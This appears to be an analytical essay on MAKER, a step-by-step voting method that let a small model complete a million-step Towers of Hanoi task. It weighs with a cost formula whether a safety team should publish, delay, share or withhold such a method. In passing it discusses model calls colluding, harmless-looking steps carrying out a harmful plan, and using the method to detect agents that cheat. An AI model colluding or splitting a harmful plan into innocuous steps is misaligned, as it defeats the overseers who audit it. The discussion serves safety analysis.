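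The full run used k = 3, which required more than 3.1 million calls, and solved the puzzle without an error. According to the formula, k = 3 gives a 95% chance of success only if the model errs on fewer than 0.36% of its answers. GPT-4.1 mini erred on roughly 0.1% of its normal-length answers.

A single success is weak evidence of a high success rate, since a method that worked one time in five could also have succeeded on its first run. The votes are better evidence, because the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round, as the theory predicts.

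### When the model repeats a mistake

The formula assumes that the model's errors on a step are independent, with the same error rate on every step. Step 10,241 shows how these assumptions can fail. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some responses the model read one list in reverse. It then moved disk 13 onto disk 14, which was at the bottom of its peg under ten other disks. The harness needed 18 votes to settle this step, far more than for any other, though the right answer won.

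The correct reading would probably have lost the vote if the model had preferred the wrong one. If a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, a vote with k = 4 picks the right answer only 16% of the time. Raising k to 10 lowers that to under 2%. With k = 4, one such step would limit the success rate of the whole million-step task to 16% but hardly change the model's average accuracy.

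Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini attempt the same 10,000 steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. This is weak evidence that the errors are independent. With an error rate of one in 1,000, independent errors would coincide on an average of 0.01 steps in the whole test. Even if errors coincided 50 times as often as that, there would still be about a 61% chance of seeing no shared errors.

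The full run was a better test. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps. The number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues accepted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, and it fell when they discarded both. Discarding them barely changed the average error rate, so it helped mainly by removing mistakes that the model was likely to repeat. Rewording the prompt between votes or using several different models might remove more of these.

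### Tasks that do not split cleanly

The Towers of Hanoi suits MAKER unusually well. The steps are known in advance, a few lines of text describe the position, and each move has one right answer. An agent that repairs software has to discover the steps as it goes, and may need to remember why it changed a file an hour ago. It can also fix a bug in many ways that don't match word for word. Another model could judge whether two repairs are equivalent, but it would make mistakes too.

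Voting on each step doesn't help with a bad plan either. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which produces the plan, from execution, and they gave the model its plan to test execution alone. They also tried a more general version in which agents vote on how to split a problem. As they raised k, its accuracy on the test problems rose to 100% for multiplying two five-digit numbers and 95% for two six-digit numbers. But arithmetic also has one right answer, so this is weak evidence about how the method would do on open-ended work.

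### If a safety team had found it first

Suppose a safety team had these results in mid-2025 and had told nobody. It would first have to look for prior art. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald had devised a test for when to stop collecting evidence. Researchers had been letting language models vote on final answers since 2022, and a 2025 paper had applied Wald's test to models' reasoning. The team's new contribution would be voting on every tiny step and showing that this worked for a million steps.

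The theoretical paper *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) derives a principle mathematically, treats MAKER as an example of it, and concludes that engineers reached it independently. The paper came out seven months after MAKER and discusses it, so it can't show that anyone else was about to publish the method, but it suggests that the idea follows naturally from known ones. DeepSeek took 130 days to match o1, which OpenAI had announced. Without an announcement to prompt competitors, rediscovering MAKER would probably take longer, and nine months is a reasonable guess.

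Almost anyone who can program could use the method, and it works with cheap models. Withholding the code would achieve little, because the method can be described in one sentence. Restricted sharing could easily fail for the same reason.

The most certain safety benefit is fewer mistakes in long, repetitive work such as processing benefit claims. Meyerson and colleagues think developers could also audit each call more easily, and separate calls would be less able to collude, because each one receives little information and controls very little. They suggest that small models may be less dangerous than large ones. They didn't test any of this, and a series of harmless-looking steps can still carry out a harmful plan, since a call that only copies a file has no information about what the copy is for.

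A criminal could run the method on a downloaded model, but it would help less with breaking into a network than its million-step record suggests, because few steps in a break-in have a single right answer that several attempts would reproduce exactly.

Outside checking would be especially valuable here, because whether a model repeats its mistakes depends on the model and the task, and one team can't test them all. Publication also lets readers catch smaller errors, such as the reversed inequality sign at the start of the derivation of k in the paper's appendix, although the final formula is correct.

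### The four options in numbers

The team could compare its options with a simple formula:

value = (T − d) × (G + C − M − X × A)

T is the rediscovery time in months and d is the length of any delay. If d is longer than T, the value is zero. G is the safety gain from each month of earlier access, C is the value of outside checking and M is the harm from misuse, all measured in units of one serious accident prevented. A is the number of days by which each month of earlier access brings dangerous AI closer, and X is the harm from losing one of those days, in the same unit. Withholding has a value of zero because everyone then gets the method after T months, when somebody else publishes it.

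The inputs below are illustrative, not measured. For restricted sharing, we assume that the large developers build the harness for 30% of the world's agents but cause 90% of the acceleration.

| Input per month of earlier access | Publishing | Restricted sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain (G) | 10 | 3 |
| Outside checking (C) | 2 | 1 |
| Misuse (M) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Days of acceleration (A) | 0.1 | 0.09 |
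| Harm per day (X) | 40 | 40 |
| Net value per month | 6 | 0 |

With a rediscovery time of nine months, publishing immediately is worth 9 × 6 = 54. Delaying by six months leaves three months of earlier access, which is worth 3 × 6 = 18. Restricted sharing is worth zero because it keeps most of the acceleration and loses most of the safety gain. Withholding is also worth zero, so the team should publish immediately.

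### Which input reverses the answer

Publishing beats a six-month delay however long others would take to find the method, because that time, T, multiplies the benefits and the harms alike. If they would take three months, publishing is worth 18 and the delay is worth nothing. If they would take two years, publishing is worth 144 and the delay is worth 108. If someone else will find the method soon, there is therefore less reason to worry about the decision, but that isn't a reason to publish.

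Withholding would become as good as publishing if misuse were four times as harmful, or if the safety gain fell from 10 to 4. The safety gain could fall that far if few real tasks split cleanly, but the method would then also speed up AI less, so A would fall along with G.

The harm per day, X, is different because it doesn't depend on the method. Publishing MAKER breaks even when X is 100, so someone who thinks a day of acceleration is as bad as 40 serious accidents should publish, and someone who thinks it is as bad as 200 should withhold, even if they agree about everything else.

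In this formula, delay can be the best option only if something changes while the team waits. Suppose misuse would do 15 units of harm a month until a defence was ready in six months, and 2 units a month after that. Publishing immediately would then be worth −24, while waiting six months would still be worth 18. MAKER doesn't expose a flaw that anyone needs to fix, so the team would have little reason to wait longer than the few weeks it needs to check its work.

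### How much capability externalities matter

People who work on AI safety disagree widely about A and X. In January 2023 some of them argued about this in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, in which OpenAI's chief executive called capabilities and alignment "almost the same thing".

One commenter thought that avoiding all safety work that also advances capabilities would mean giving up realistic approaches in return for small delays. The X in the formula comes from this commenter's proposal to judge research by its safety progress minus X times the acceleration it causes. The commenter estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1%. That is less than 0.3 days a month for the whole field, so assuming 0.1 days for MAKER alone favors the case for secrecy.

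Another commenter agreed that the balance of safety and capabilities is what matters, but didn't trust researchers to estimate it, since money, competition and wishful thinking push them towards work that improves capabilities. This commenter wanted researchers to choose topics where measurements show no gain in general capabilities. For example, making an image classifier resist manipulated pictures makes it slightly worse at classifying ordinary ones. But the commenter's list of general capabilities included "executing clear instructions", which MAKER improves. The first commenter replied that any work which makes practical systems more robust also improves capabilities as a side effect, so the rule would exclude most reliability research.

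The two commenters also disagreed about ChatGPT. Like Leake's supporters, the second blamed alignment research for helping to create it. The first blamed the publicity for the excitement that followed, and pointed out that Anthropic had trained a similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting attention. Meyerson and colleagues present MAKER as a new way to scale AI. A team that publishes it could follow Anthropic's example by releasing the paper without advertising it that way.

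The first commenter's estimate is persuasive for safety research as a whole, but it is an average, and a method that demonstrably removes errors is likely to be well above it. The second commenter is right that the inventors are not in a good position to judge how far above it their method is, so the team should ask outsiders to estimate A and X. This would also guard against the unilateralist's curse.

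The forum post *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* disputes Paul Christiano's related claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback was "increasingly overdetermined", meaning that other people would have developed it anyway. The post replies that AI research is not an efficient market and that an idea that seems obvious to its inventor may not occur to anyone else. As evidence, it claims that the technique of writing out a chain of thought stayed within a small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon for several years. A commenter doubted this and thought the technique spread once models were good enough to benefit from it. This is a disagreement about T in the formula, so settling it would change how much the decision matters but not which option is best.

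Another commenter on the post estimates that the harm from capability externalities is between 1% and 10% of the value of safety work, and probably nearer 1%. In the illustrative inputs for MAKER, the harm is 4 and the safety gain is 10, so the harm is 40% of the gain, and publishing is still the better choice.

Other arguments support a much higher X. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a hypothetical in which making AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research, including four problems that each need 25 consecutive years of work. Hiring more people would speed up the rest but not those four, so no amount of extra safety research could make up for a lost year. By contrast, Christiano's 2023 arithmetic, in which later delays cancel the harm of early progress on agents, would make X zero.

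### Speeding up the skills that safety research needs

A 2026 LessWrong post discusses a bolder proposal that safety researchers should deliberately improve the abilities AI needs to do safety research, such as reasoning about philosophical questions whose answers nobody can check. Supporters, including the researchers Greenblatt and Stastny, hope that AI could then take over safety work before it reaches more dangerous milestones. They accept that this might somewhat speed up AI development in general.

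The post's author considers this a bad bet. The weaknesses that make AI poor at safety research, such as unreliability on tasks with no checkable answer, also hold back AI research in general, so fixing them would speed up both. Some safety projects mainly need time, including campaigns for a pause and ways to verify how others use their chips. If people can't trust an AI's motives, they can't hand it safety research, however capable it is. The author recalls that asking a model to "think step by step" once looked harmless but later led to reasoning models.

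This objection mostly doesn't apply to MAKER, because the method needs answers that can be compared and so does little for philosophical reasoning. A safety team could use it to search millions of records for signs that an agent has cheated, but a developer could also use it to clean training data, so it wouldn't benefit only safety.

The author also notices that some supporters contradict themselves. They say these abilities will be easy to improve because companies have neglected them, but also that there is no danger of speeding up progress because companies have already made all the easy improvements. A team with MAKER could make the same mistake by assuming a long rediscovery time when it counts the accidents prevented and a short one when it counts the harm.

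### A training method for large laboratories

The answer can change if the technique is a training method that only companies with huge numbers of chips can use. Suppose it halves errors on every kind of long task and others would take a year to rediscover it. The illustrative safety gain is now 20 a month, because every agent built on the improved models benefits. Outside checking and misuse count for only 1 each, since few outsiders could run the method. Acceleration rises to 0.6 days a month because the companies that can use the method are the ones building the next generation of AI.

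| Option | Net value per month | Months of earlier access | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | −4 | 12 | −48 |
| Delay six months | −4 | 6 | −24 |
| Restricted sharing | −5.2 | 12 | −62 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under restricted sharing, the recipients are assumed to account for 80% of the safety gain, half of the checking, 10% of the misuse and 90% of the acceleration. Restricted sharing has the worst result because it keeps more of the acceleration than of the safety gain.

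For the training method, withholding is better at X = 40, but publishing is better if X is below about 33. A team that puts X at 30 should therefore publish both MAKER and the training method. At 40 it should publish MAKER and withhold the training method, and above 100 it should withhold both. The decision about the training method is much closer than the one about MAKER, so the team should spend more effort on its estimates and less on general arguments about openness.

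A small safety group may not be able to withhold such a method, because the group would need a large company's computers to test whether it works, and the company would learn the method by running the test.

If the discoverer is a leading AI company, withholding is no longer worth zero, because the company will use the method itself. Assume that its own use causes half of the acceleration but provides only a fifth of the safety gain, since most agents run on other companies' models. Those effects occur whether or not the company publishes, so publishing adds only the remaining safety gain of 16 and 0.3 days of acceleration a month. The net value of publishing is then 16 + 1 − 1 − 12 = 4 a month, or +48 over the year, compared with −48 for the safety group. The company should therefore publish, even though the safety group should keep the method secret at the same X of 40.
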